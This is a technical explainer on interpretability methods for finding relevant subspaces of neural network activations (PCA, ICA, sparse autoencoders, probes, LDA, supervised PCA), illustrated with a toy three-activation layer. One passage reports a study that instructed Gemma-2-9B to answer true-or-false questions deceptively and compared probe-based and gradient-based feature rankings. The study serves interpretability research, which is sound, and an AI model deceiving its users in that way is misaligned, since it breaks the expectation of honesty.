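# Using labels or model responses to find the relevant subspaces of neural network activations

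## Activations, subspaces and what can be used to choose among them

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, which the next layer uses to compute its own, and the last list is the prediction. What these numbers represent is learned in training, not chosen in advance. A given prediction often depends on only a small part of the information in a layer's list. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, want to find that part, usually as a few directions in the space of all possible lists. They can search using the lists alone, or they can also use labels, such as a person's note that a photograph contains stripes, or measure how the network's output changes when the list changes. These sources of information often lead to different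 directions, and a little geometry is needed to see why.

### Vectors, directions and subspaces

A layer's activation vector, written $a$, is the list of $D$ numbers it produces for one input. An image network usually has a separate vector for each location in the picture, and a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has one for each token (a word or part of a word). *Explaining Explainability* (2024) splits the network at the layer of interest into a function $g$, which maps the input to $a$, and a function $h$, which maps $a$ to the output. What the layer encodes therefore depends on $g$, and how the network uses that information depends on $h$.

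A direction is a vector $u$ of length 1, and the inner product $u^\top a$ measures how far $a$ lies along it. If $u$ has one entry equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere, $u^\top a$ is a single entry of $a$, but for most directions it combines many entries.

Much interpretability work assumes that networks store concepts along directions, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives each feature (a property of the input) a direction $w_i$ and writes the activation vector as the sum $a = \sum_i f_i w_i$, where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The paper's main reason for expecting this is that a layer typically starts with a linear function, so a neuron can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step, while the network would need extra layers to extract a feature stored some other way. However, the hypothesis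 does not hold for every feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle that requires two directions.

So the general object is a subspace: the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions. Take $d$ directions of length 1, all perpendicular to one another, and make them the columns of a matrix $U$, so that $U^\top U = I$. For any activation vector, the $d$ numbers in $U^\top a$ are its coordinates inside the subspace, and

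$$UU^\top a$$

is its orthogonal projection, the point of the subspace closest to $a$. Suppose $a = (3, 1, 2)$ and the subspace consists of the single direction $u = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. Then $u^\top a = 4/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$, the projection is $(2, 2, 0)$, and the leftover $(1, -1, 2)$ is perpendicular to $u$. The two parts add up to $a$ again, which is why a researcher can delete or replace one of them and leave the other alone. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, apply the same fact to several subspaces at once. If the blocks $U_1, \dots, U_K$ are mutually perpendicular and together fill the whole space, then $\sum_k U_k U_k^\top a = a$, and inserting this split into a network leaves its predictions unchanged.

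The projection $UU^\top a$ depends only on the subspace. Rotating the columns of $U$ within the subspace changes the coordinates $U^\top a$ but not the projection, so a method can identify a subspace without identifying any particular direction inside it.

The gradient describes the other half of the network, from $a$ to the output. Pick one output number $y$, say the score that an image classifier gives to "basketball". Its gradient with respect to the activations is the vector $\nabla y = (\partial y/\partial a_1, \dots, \partial y/\partial a_D)$, and for a small change $\delta$,

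$$y(a + \delta) \approx y(a) + \nabla y^\top \delta .$$

Moving a small distance $\varepsilon$ along $u$ therefore changes the output by about $\varepsilon\, u^\top \nabla y$, and a small move at right angles to the gradient hardly changes it. Computing the gradient takes little compute, since one backward pass through the network yields all $D$ entries. But the gradient describes only small moves from one point. For example, the function $\max(0, t)$, which is common in networks, is flat for negative $t$, so its gradient there is zero even though a large enough increase in $t$ would raise the output.

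### Why single neurons are often poor units

Reading the entries of $a$ one at a time is simpler than looking for subspaces, but whether it makes sense depends first on the layer. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reserves the word "neuron" for entries that come straight after an elementwise nonlinearity, a function like $\max(0, t)$ applied to each number separately. Without such a step, nothing distinguishes the individual entries from any other directions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with word embeddings, the vectors from which a language model starts. If the embeddings are all multiplied by an invertible matrix, and the weights applied to them are multiplied by its inverse, every entry changes but the model's output stays the same. They say the same of the transformer's residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its result.

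Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. A rotation alone can cause this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with two features aligned with the axes of two neurons, then rotates both features by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost, so projecting the activations onto those directions still separates the features cleanly.

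Polysemanticity can also come from superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The smallest example that Shi and colleagues give stores two on-off features in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. The first feature can be recovered as $\max(0, h)$ and the second as $\max(0, -h)$. This fails only when both features are on, which seldom happens if each is rare. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained networks comes from superposition and how much comes from rotation or accidents of training.

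The case against using individual neurons as units of analysis has weakened recently. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the language model Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. About 200 neurons accounted for almost all of the behaviour, and they needed roughly as many features when they used a sparse autoencoder (a learned dictionary of directions). The circuits were about 100 times larger when they instead used the entries of the blocks' outputs, which are one linear map after the neurons.

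*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports more mixed results. A neuron is about as coherent at its strongest activations as a feature from a transcoder, a learned sparse replacement for a block of the network, but it is less coherent over its wider range. In a test of 1,500 specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired most strongly on the phrase itself in about three quarters of cases, while neurons almost never did.

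Directions are still a reasonable default, because each neuron is itself a direction and a search over all directions can return one. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the unit of analysis as a hypothesis to test in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, which seems right. But a layer has $D$ neurons and infinitely many directions, so a search needs a criterion for choosing among subspaces.

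### Three sources of information

An activation-only method uses only the activation vectors collected by running many inputs through the network. For example, principal component analysis picks the directions in which these vectors vary most, and sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary and reconstruct each vector from a few of its entries.

Labels add information about each input from outside the network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) runs photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs through a network, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activation vectors. The vector perpendicular to the dividing plane is the direction for "striped". Many later methods follow the same steps. A small model trained to predict a label from activations is called a probe, and methods that choose directions by their relation to labels are called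 label-based.

The choice of labels matters a great deal. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The model's activations already encoded the board linearly, but the first labels did not match that encoding.

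The third source is the model's response, meaning how the output changes with the activations or how the network computes the output from them. Researchers can measure it with gradients or with relevance scores, which divide an output into shares and assign them to individual activations or subspaces. They can also intervene by overwriting part of $a$, running the rest of the network and observing the output. Methods that choose directions by their effect on the output, or their contribution to it, are response-aware.

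A researcher can use labels to find what a layer encodes, and model responses to find what the output depends on. These can differ greatly, because networks also encode information they don't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could read properties of a sentence, such as its tense or a singular or plural subject, about equally well whether or not the network's task required them.

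Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied one small vision model that counts black shapes on a grid, and found that probes can do well on activations that don't affect its answer and poorly on activations that do. In the final layers, probes could read the total count from the positions of the shapes with over 90% accuracy, but overwriting the activations at those positions did not change the answer. The model takes its answer from a separate summary token, and by that stage the shapes' positions probably no longer feed into that token. In the middle layers, probes did poorly at the same positions, but copying the activations of one shape from an image with two shapes into the run on an image with only that shape changed the model's answer from one to two.

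Both of those studies compare tasks or places in a network. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about choosing among directions within one layer. The researchers instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, took a probe for truth, and broke the layer's activations into sparse-autoencoder features. They ranked the features once by alignment with the probe's weights and once by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

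Some of that gap comes from looking only at the probe's weights. When Tiwari and colleagues also accounted for how strongly each feature fires, a selection based on the probe, made without using the model's output, flipped 17.6% of answers. So labels can lead to directions that affect the output, but they aren't guaranteed to.

Responses are also limited, because they show that the output depends on a subspace but not what that subspace represents. They can also mislead about how much the subspace matters. Hu and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers disabled some of a language model's attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) and later components partly compensated. The measured effect therefore reflected both the loss of the heads and the compensation.

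Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, and the scale helps in sorting out what each kind of evidence can support:

1. Some decoder can extract information about the feature from the activations.
2. A decoder of a stated type, such as a linear one, can recover its value to a stated accuracy.
3. A method has recovered the feature's actual direction.
4. Replacing the activations with a reconstruction from the recovered features preserves the model's behaviour.
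5. Intervening on the feature changes behaviour by the expected route.
6. The account predicts the results of changes on which nobody fitted it.

A successful probe supports the first two levels. The fifth requires measuring the model's response to an actual intervention, because a gradient only predicts the effect of a small intervention.

A method can use labels and responses together. The 2017 method does this in its second step, which takes the inner product of the output's gradient with the direction for "striped" to see whether moving the activations in that direction would raise the score for, say, "zebra".

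A method can also use model responses without concept labels. Chormai and colleagues introduce principal relevant component analysis, which looks for the subspace that carries the most relevance for a prediction. They call their approach "purely unsupervised", meaning that nobody has to annotate images with concepts such as stripes or watermarks. Someone still has to pick an output to explain. In their experiments, they fitted the method separately for each class. They used class labels to select 500 training images of that class, and they used the network's response for that class's score. An activation-only method is unsupervised in a stricter sense, because it doesn't use the output.

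### A three-activation example

A toy network with a layer of three activations keeps these distinctions apart. Let $a = (a_1, a_2, a_3)$, where the entries are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variances 9, 1 and 4. The output is

$$y = 2\max(0, a_2),$$

and a concept, which people can label, is present exactly when $a_3 > 0$, that is, for half of all inputs.

The first activation varies the most but is unrelated to the output or the concept. The second varies the least and is the only one the output depends on. The gradient is $(0, 2, 0)$ when $a_2$ is positive and zero when it is negative. The third encodes the label but does not affect the output. Because the three are independent, none of them gives any information about another.

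Each direction here coincides with a single neuron, which keeps the arithmetic short. If we rotated the space, every neuron would mix all three directions, but the variances along those directions, the output and the labels would stay the same. Real layers also differ from this example in that their activations are usually correlated, so the direction that carries a label may partly overlap with one that drives the output. A method can then find a subspace close to the right one for the wrong reason.

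## What activations alone can and cannot identify

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest activation-only method, and the toy layer above exposes its main weakness. It finds its first component by solving

$$\max_{u^\top u = 1} \operatorname{Var}(u^\top a) = \max_{u^\top u = 1} u^\top \Sigma u ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The solution is the eigenvector of $\Sigma$ with the largest eigenvalue. Each later component maximises the remaining variance while staying perpendicular to the earlier ones. For activations with mean zero, the first $d$ components also span the $d$-dimensional subspace with the smallest average reconstruction error $\|a - UU^\top a\|^2$.

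In the toy layer, $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries 9, 1 and 4, so PCA returns the three axes in the order $a_1$, $a_3$, $a_2$. The first two components retain 13/14, or 93%, of the variance. But the output depends only on $a_2$, so if a researcher keeps only those two components and passes $(a_1, 0, a_3)$ to the rest of the network, the output is zero for every input.

The ranking also depends on arbitrary scaling. If we multiply $a_2$ by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the network computes the same function, but the second activation now has a variance of 100 and ranks first.

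### Independence and the rotation problem

PCA did find the right three directions, because they are perpendicular and have different variances. Concepts in a real layer need not have either property. Independent component analysis (ICA) doesn't require perpendicular directions and looks for statistically independent coordinates. Algorithms usually search for the least Gaussian coordinates, since a mixture of independent variables tends to be more Gaussian than the variables themselves. *ICA Lens* (2026) revives ICA as a lightweight alternative to sparse autoencoders for language models.

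On the toy layer, ICA fails completely:

1. Rescale the activations to variance 1, giving $s = (a_1/3,\, a_2,\, a_3/2)$. The entries of $s$ are independent standard Gaussians.
2. Rotate them: $s' = Rs$. The distribution of $s$ is perfectly round, so the entries of $s'$ are independent standard Gaussians too.
3. With $A$ the diagonal matrix with entries 3, 1 and 2, we can write the activations as $a = As$ or as $a = (AR^\top)s'$. Both descriptions imply exactly the same distribution of activation vectors.
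4. A method that uses only activation vectors must give the same answer whichever description is true, so it cannot be right in both cases.

Collecting more data doesn't help, because the two distributions are identical. This is what researchers mean when they call a problem non-identifiable.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a much more general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For two or more independent factors $z$ with almost any distribution, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, although every entry of $f(z)$ depends on every entry of $z$. One way to build such a function is to stretch each factor until it is Gaussian, rotate, and then undo the stretching. Any data generated from $z$ could therefore equally have come from $f(z)$, and a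 method that perfectly separates the entries of $z$ would completely mix the entries of $f(z)$.

The theorem is consistent with ICA, which recovers independent non-Gaussian factors, because ICA assumes that the factors were mixed linearly, and the $f$ just described is nonlinear unless the factors are Gaussian. The theorem rules out recovery without assumptions about both the model and the data. Locatello and colleagues say that methods with suitable assumptions may work in practice.

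Experiments by Locatello et al. (2019) suggest that the popular methods of the time didn't build in suitable assumptions. They trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it, using six training objectives and seven image datasets with known factors such as shape and position. They scored how well each learned number matched a single factor. The choice of objective explained only 37% of the variance in these scores. Objective and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. No score that they could compute without labels reliably identified the good runs.

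A few labels help considerably with that selection problem. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained another 52,000 models and found that 100 labelled images, at most 0.5% of a data set, were enough to choose good models among those trained without labels. Adding the labels to the training objective gave better results in 70.5% of comparisons, and still did in 67.5% when each label had a 10% chance of being random. The advantage of training on the labels disappeared when the 100 labels covered only two of the factors.

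Models trained on the labels alone did worse than models that also used the unlabelled images. So the labels mostly helped to choose among solutions that the unlabelled data could not distinguish. The images were simple renderings with a short, complete list of factors, but nobody has such a list for a language model.

### When concepts are recoverable without labels

Those studies train representations from scratch. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, ask the corresponding question about a network that somebody has already trained. They assume that the layer encodes the concept strengths $z$ linearly, as $a = Az$ with $A$ invertible. A method identifies the concepts if it is guaranteed to return a matrix $M$ such that $Ma$ equals $z$ up to the order and scale of the entries. They give four sets of conditions that are sufficient:

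| Method | What the concepts must satisfy | How the layer must encode them |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | Perpendicular directions |
| ICA | Independent, at most one of them Gaussian | Any linearly independent directions |
| Disjoint mechanisms | Any distribution, but each concept changes different pixels | Any linearly independent directions; activations respond only to changes in the concepts |
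| Independent mechanisms | Any distribution, but the concepts' effects on the pixels are perpendicular, in proportions that vary between images | As for disjoint mechanisms |

The last two methods, introduced in the same paper, are designed for correlated concepts. Both use the gradient of the activations with respect to the input to find the pixels each candidate direction responds to. The disjoint-mechanisms method adjusts the directions until they respond to different pixels. This requires the first half of the network as well as the activation vectors, but neither labels nor the network's output.

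The condition about varying proportions addresses a remaining ambiguity. If "left sky" and "right sky" always affect the image in the same proportions, for example, then "upper sky" and "lower sky" fit equally well.

Leemann and colleagues tested the methods on rendered shapes in which two factors were correlated. The disjoint-mechanisms method matched the true factors best in 11 of 12 cases, with scores up to 29% higher than those of the model's own axes, while PCA made the match worse in all 12. In a small classifier, ICA scored 0.65 out of 1 when the factors were uncorrelated. At one level of correlation, ICA scored 0.31 and disjoint mechanisms scored 0.39, which is still far from recovering the factors. The researchers acknowledge that real images seldom satisfy their conditions exactly. For text, it isn't obvious what would replace separate groups of pixels.

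### What sparsity assumes

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on a different assumption, that each input contains only a few of the many concepts a network can represent. In its basic form, an SAE computes feature strengths $f$ from an activation vector and then rebuilds the vector from learned directions $w_i$ of length 1:

$$f = \max(0,\, Ea + b), \qquad \hat a = \sum_i f_i w_i .$$

Training adjusts $E$, $b$ and the directions to minimise the average of

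$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards having few nonzero entries in $f$ and keeping them small. TopK SAEs replace this penalty by keeping only the $k$ largest entries of $f$. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the activation space has dimensions, so that it can represent features in superposition.

We can use sparsity to choose between rotated descriptions that fit the activations equally well, by preferring the one whose coefficients have the smallest total size. If a feature occurs alone with strength 1, describing it with its own direction takes one coefficient of size 1. With two axes rotated by 45 degrees, it takes two coefficients of size 0.71, for a total of 1.41. But this only works if the data are sparse. In the toy layer, all three activations are nonzero on every input, so no sparse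 description exists, and if an SAE has to leave something out, dropping $a_2$ adds the least error.

Even for sparse data, the guarantees are narrow. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical result that if any $2m$ directions in a dictionary are linearly independent, each vector has at most one description in that dictionary that uses $m$ or fewer directions. Recovering the dictionary itself takes further assumptions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a recent proof that SAEs recover the true features if the features are extremely sparse and no two of their directions have a positive inner product.

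*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that it is poorly understood whether trained SAEs meet such conditions. The usual one-layer encoder is probably too simple to compute the ideal sparse description. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) notes that small changes in dictionary size, sparsity or initialisation can produce very different dictionaries with similar reconstruction error.

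The concepts an SAE finds also depend on its type. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) analysed the region of activation space in which each feature can switch on. For the standard SAE this region is a half-space, so the SAE can only isolate a concept if a flat boundary separates it from the others. A TopK SAE can separate concepts by angle, but its fixed limit on the number of active features suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions. In the paper's experiments, SAEs missed concepts that violated these assumptions, so two SAEs with equally good reconstructions can find different concepts in the same layer.

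### Concepts that occur together

Suppose two concepts with perpendicular directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ always occur together at strength 1. Representing them with two separate features gives a sparsity penalty of 2. A single feature pointing along $w_1 + w_2$ reconstructs the same activations exactly with a penalty of only 1.41, so merging the concepts lowers the objective. No other activation-only method could separate them either, since the activations all lie on one line. Labels for the same inputs would not help, because they would always agree. A researcher would have to find inputs that contain one concept without the other, or move the activations along each direction separately and observe the output.

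Partial overlap also causes trouble, at least when the dictionary is too small. *Feature Hedging* (2025) studies an SAE with a single feature and data with two concepts, where the second occurs only if the first does (as "poodle" implies "dog"). The best single direction lies between the first concept and the sum of both. We can calculate that if both concepts have strength 1 and the second accompanies half the occurrences of the first, the direction with the smallest reconstruction error is tilted about 32 degrees from the first concept towards the second.

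Hedging happens because the squared error is lower when the SAE reconstructs two concepts imperfectly than when it reconstructs only one perfectly. When two concepts tend to exclude each other, the SAE mixes a negative amount of one into the feature for the other, and a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't fix this. A larger dictionary should reduce hedging, but nobody knows how many features a language model has, so it's hard to know when a dictionary is large enough.

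### Concepts with several dimensions

An SAE feature has one direction, while some concepts, like the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier, need two or more. Suppose an SAE reconstructs points on a circle of radius 1 using only one direction for each point. Even if coefficients can be negative, it needs 16 directions to reconstruct every point to within 0.1, and 158 to reconstruct every point to within 0.01. If it can combine two directions for each point, it needs only two in total to reconstruct every point perfectly.

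*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that, in general, an SAE that can use only $k < d$ active features for a concept that fills $d$ dimensions needs a number of directions that grows at least in proportion to $(1/\varepsilon)^{(d-k)/k}$ as the permitted error $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The paper also shows that the sparsity penalty encourages splitting the concept into more directions even when there are enough active features. For a point halfway between two perpendicular directions, the penalty is 1.41 times the point's length if the SAE describes it with both directions, but only the point's length if the dictionary has a direction pointing straight at it. Adding that direction lowers the penalty without expanding what the dictionary can represent.

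Their remedy still uses only activations. It replaces single directions with small groups of directions and applies sparsity to the groups, so a whole subspace counts as one feature. In the language model GPT-2, for example, they picked the group that best detected weekday names and used its coordinates to predict which weekday the text mentioned. Accuracy averaged 86% over ten such families of concepts, compared with 69% for the best ordinary SAE with the same number of directions. The groups reconstructed activations slightly less accurately and were harder to describe in a sentence.

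The groups also affected behaviour. In the language model Mistral-7B, removing the "months" subspace from the activations cut the probability of a month name from 86% to 41% in contexts that called for one. The training had used no model outputs, so a search using activations alone can find a subspace that the model uses.

Curved shapes pose a similar problem. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B's activations for ages, temperatures, colours and years lie along smooth curves and surfaces, called manifolds. Moving activations from one point on a manifold to another changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the geometry matters for the output.

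An SAE could represent a manifold with a few features that act as shared coordinates for all of it, or with features that each cover their own small piece. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama fell between the two, with many overlapping and partly redundant features. Among the features for calendar years, some fired on years with the same last digit, while others tracked the decade. Goodfire's summary *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes one feature for cold weather that fires at one end of the temperature curve and another for extreme heat that fires at the other end. Both labels are accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from either one that the model has a temperature scale.

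### Searching for whole subspaces

Some methods look for subspaces from the start instead of assembling them afterwards from single directions. Mixtures of factor analysers fit a separate low-dimensional subspace to each region of activation space. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) introduces neighbour distance minimisation, which splits the whole space into perpendicular subspaces that apply to every input.

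The idea is that many features come in mutually exclusive groups. If the previous word is "the", it isn't any other word. Suppose three such features lie in a horizontal plane and two others lie along the vertical axis, and each input has at most one from each group. Projected onto the horizontal plane, the activation vectors fall on three lines, so most points have a close neighbour. Projected onto a plane that mixes the two groups, they spread out and their neighbours are further away. The method therefore looks for perpendicular blocks $U_1, \dots, U_S$, which together fill the space, that minimise

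$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\, \min_{m \neq n}\, \big\| U_s^\top a_n - U_s^\top a_m \big\| .$$

This makes the subspaces roughly as independent of one another as possible, though the features inside each subspace can still depend on one another. The procedure chooses the number and size of the subspaces by starting with many small ones and merging any pair that still shares too much information. In a synthetic layer with 40 features in two groups, compressed into 12 dimensions, it separated the groups almost perfectly.

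Huang and Hahn tested their method on a real model, GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had established what information certain layers pass on, such as the previous word or the position of a sentence's subject. They swapped the contents of one subspace at a time between inputs and measured how far the effect on the output was concentrated in a few subspaces. On a scale where 0 means that every subspace has an equal effect and 1 means that a single subspace has all of it, their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for clusters of SAE features, 0.38 for the better of two PCA versions and 0.21 for random subspaces. But before adjusting for the size and variance of the subspaces, the SAE clusters did better in two of the five tests.

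They also gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 prompts stating, for example, that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then asked it to name the prize. Swapping one subspace mainly disrupted the answer from the model's memory, while swapping another mainly disrupted the answer copied from the prompt. This result is impressive because the method never uses the model's output to search for subspaces.

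However, the GPT-2 scores are for the hyperparameters that Huang and Hahn found to score best on those same tests. They searched for subspaces using activations alone but used the model's responses to choose among the results, much as Locatello and colleagues needed labels to choose among their runs. The method also assumes that the subspaces are perpendicular and starts from blocks of at least 32 dimensions, so it may miss a variable that occupies only one or two. It does not rank subspaces by their importance for a prediction. On the three-activation layer, with one dimension per block, it would return the same three axes as PCA, without singling out $a_2$.

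### What an activation-only search offers

Researchers often want to study more than one prediction. An activation-only decomposition doesn't depend on a particular output, so they can train it once and reuse it for questions they didn't anticipate. Several groups have released SAEs for whole families of language models for this kind of reuse. By contrast, researchers usually have to train a new probe for each concept and run a new relevance analysis for each output. Some newer SAEs also use labels or outputs in training.

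Decomposing activations without labels also doesn't require a list of concepts. Leemann and colleagues describe an image classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. A decomposition of its activations pointed to darkness as a relevant concept, and most of the training pictures of jack-o'-lanterns did have dark backgrounds. Someone listing concepts to label for traffic lights could easily have left out darkness.

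Bhalla and colleagues grouped SAE features by whether they tended to fire together or tended not to, without using any concept labels. This recovered the temperature and colour manifolds they already knew about, and also one they hadn't looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions worked much worse, because features that cover different parts of one curve need not point in similar directions.

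We can still check such a dictionary against labels without limiting it to the labelled concepts. Rocchi and colleagues test whether a small set of SAE features can reconstruct the directions that a supervised model learned for human-labelled concepts. They don't penalise the SAE for its other features, since the labels cover only a small part of what a network may represent.

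## Linear methods that use labels

Suppose researchers have $n$ activation vectors and know, for each one, whether the input contains a given concept. Call the mean of the vectors with the concept $m_1$ and the mean of the others $m_0$. The simplest label-based method takes the difference of class means,

$$\delta = m_1 - m_0,$$

as the direction of the concept. It needs no training and has no settings to tune.

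In the three-activation layer, the concept is present when $a_3 > 0$. The third activation averages 1.60 with the concept and −1.60 without it, while the other two average zero in both cases. So $\delta = (0, 0, 3.19)$, and the method correctly identifies the third axis, which PCA ranked second. But moving the activations along $\delta$ does not change the output, which is $2\max(0, a_2)$. More elaborate linear methods also return the third axis here, because none of them uses the output. They give different answers when activations are correlated, when there are several classes, or when the label is a number.

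### What each method optimises

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, takes account of how much the activations vary within each class. It maximises

$$\frac{u^\top S_b\, u}{u^\top S_w\, u},$$

where $S_b$ measures the scatter of the class means around the overall mean, and $S_w$ measures the scatter of the vectors around their own class means. For two classes the solution points along $S_w^{-1}\delta$. Take two uncorrelated activations whose class means differ by 2 and 1, with within-class variances of 4 and 0.25. The difference of means is $(2, 1)$, mostly along the first activation, but LDA returns $(0.5, 4)$, mostly along the second, where the classes overlap less. Herrera-Esposito and Burge (2025), in *Supervised Quadratic Feature Analysis*, describe LDA as maximising the squared distance between class means in units of the within-class spread. This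 assumes that every class has the same covariance.

Partial least squares (PLS) finds the unit vector $u$ that maximises the covariance between the label $y$ and the coordinate $u^\top a$. Covariance is correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, so PLS tends to select directions that correlate with the label and also vary a lot. For a binary label, the first direction is $\delta$ scaled to length 1. PLS then subtracts from every activation the part that the first coordinate predicts, and finds the direction in which the remainder has the highest covariance with the label. Repeating this step can yield many directions from one binary label, whereas LDA yields only one.

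A logistic-regression probe models the probability of the concept as $\sigma(w^\top a + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. Training finds the weights $w$ that make the observed labels most likely, usually with a penalty on the length of $w$. This problem has no closed-form solution. On the toy layer, the third activation separates the two classes perfectly, so its weight would grow without limit if there were no penalty.

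All of these methods need the classes to differ linearly. If the toy label were "$|a_3|$ is large", both classes would have mean zero and none of the methods would find anything, even though $a_3$ completely determines the label. Recursive feature machines can handle such a label because they take directions from the gradients of a nonlinear predictor.

### Supervised PCA

Barshan, Ghodsi and colleagues (2010), in *Supervised Principal Component Analysis*, generalise PCA so that it looks for a whole subspace with the strongest dependence on the labels. Put the $n$ activation vectors into the columns of a $D \times n$ matrix $X$. The method uses three $n \times n$ matrices:

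- $K = X^\top U U^\top X$ contains the inner product of every pair of activation vectors after projection onto the subspace.
- $L$ contains the similarity of every pair of labels. For classes, the usual choice is $L_{ij} = 1$ if inputs $i$ and $j$ belong to the same class and 0 otherwise.
- $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, subtracts the mean, so $XH$ contains the centred activations.

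The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence by comparing the two similarity matrices. Its estimate, $\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)/(n-1)^2$, is large when inputs with similar projected activations also have similar labels. Ghojogh and Crowley (2019), in *Unsupervised and Supervised Principal Component Analysis*, spell out how this leads to an eigenproblem:

1. Drop the constant factor and insert $K$, which gives $\operatorname{tr}(X^\top U U^\top X H L H)$.
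2. A trace doesn't change when the first factors of a product move to the end, so this equals $\operatorname{tr}(U^\top X H L H X^\top U)$. Call the $D \times D$ matrix in the middle $Q = XHLHX^\top$.
3. To maximise $\operatorname{tr}(U^\top Q U)$ subject to $U^\top U = I$, add Lagrange multipliers in a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ and set the derivative of $\operatorname{tr}(U^\top Q U) - \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda^\top(U^\top U - I))$ to zero. The result is $QU = U\Lambda$.
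4. The columns of $U$ are therefore eigenvectors of $Q$, and the objective is the sum of their eigenvalues. The best $d$-dimensional subspace uses the $d$ largest.

If $L = I$, each input is similar only to itself, so the labels contain no information about which inputs belong together. $Q$ is then $n$ times the covariance matrix, and the method reduces to ordinary PCA.

We can see what class labels do by writing $L = Y^\top Y$, where $Y$ has one row per class and a 1 wherever an input belongs to that class. For class $c$, with $n_c$ members and mean $m_c$, the corresponding column of $XHY^\top$ is the sum of its members' centred activations, $n_c(m_c - m)$, where $m$ is the overall mean. So

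$$Q = \sum_{c=1}^{C} n_c^2\,(m_c - m)(m_c - m)^\top .$$

Each of the $C$ classes contributes one direction. The vectors $n_c(m_c - m)$ add up to zero, so one is redundant and $Q$ has rank at most $C - 1$. Any further columns of $U$ have eigenvalue zero and are arbitrary. *Noisy multi-label semi-supervised dimensionality reduction* (2019) notes that when an input can have several labels at once, the redundancy can disappear, and the limit on the rank is then the number of labels.

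With two classes, $Q$ is a multiple of $\delta\delta^\top$, so supervised PCA finds the same direction as the difference of means. On the toy layer, for a large balanced sample, the only nonzero entry of $Q$ is the third diagonal entry, which is about $1.27n^2$. Supervised PCA becomes a separate method only with more classes or numeric labels. For a numeric label such as temperature, setting $L_{ij} = y_i y_j$ gives one direction, the first PLS direction. A kernel that decreases with the distance between $y_i$ and $y_j$ has a higher rank, so it can return the several directions needed for a curved temperature scale.

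The choice of kernel can also make predictions worse. Papazoglou and Yin (2025), in *Covariance Supervised Principal Component Analysis*, simulated 600 variables and 100 observations with a numeric label that depended linearly on three of the variables. Supervised PCA predicted the label poorly, while PLS was among the best methods. The kernel may be the reason, since they describe a distance-based kernel as the option for numeric labels, and a linear kernel would have given the same first direction as PLS. Their own method adds $\kappa$ times the variance to the objective so that the subspace also summarises the data well. On the toy layer, this would bring back the irrelevant first activation once $\kappa$ exceeded about a quarter of $n$.

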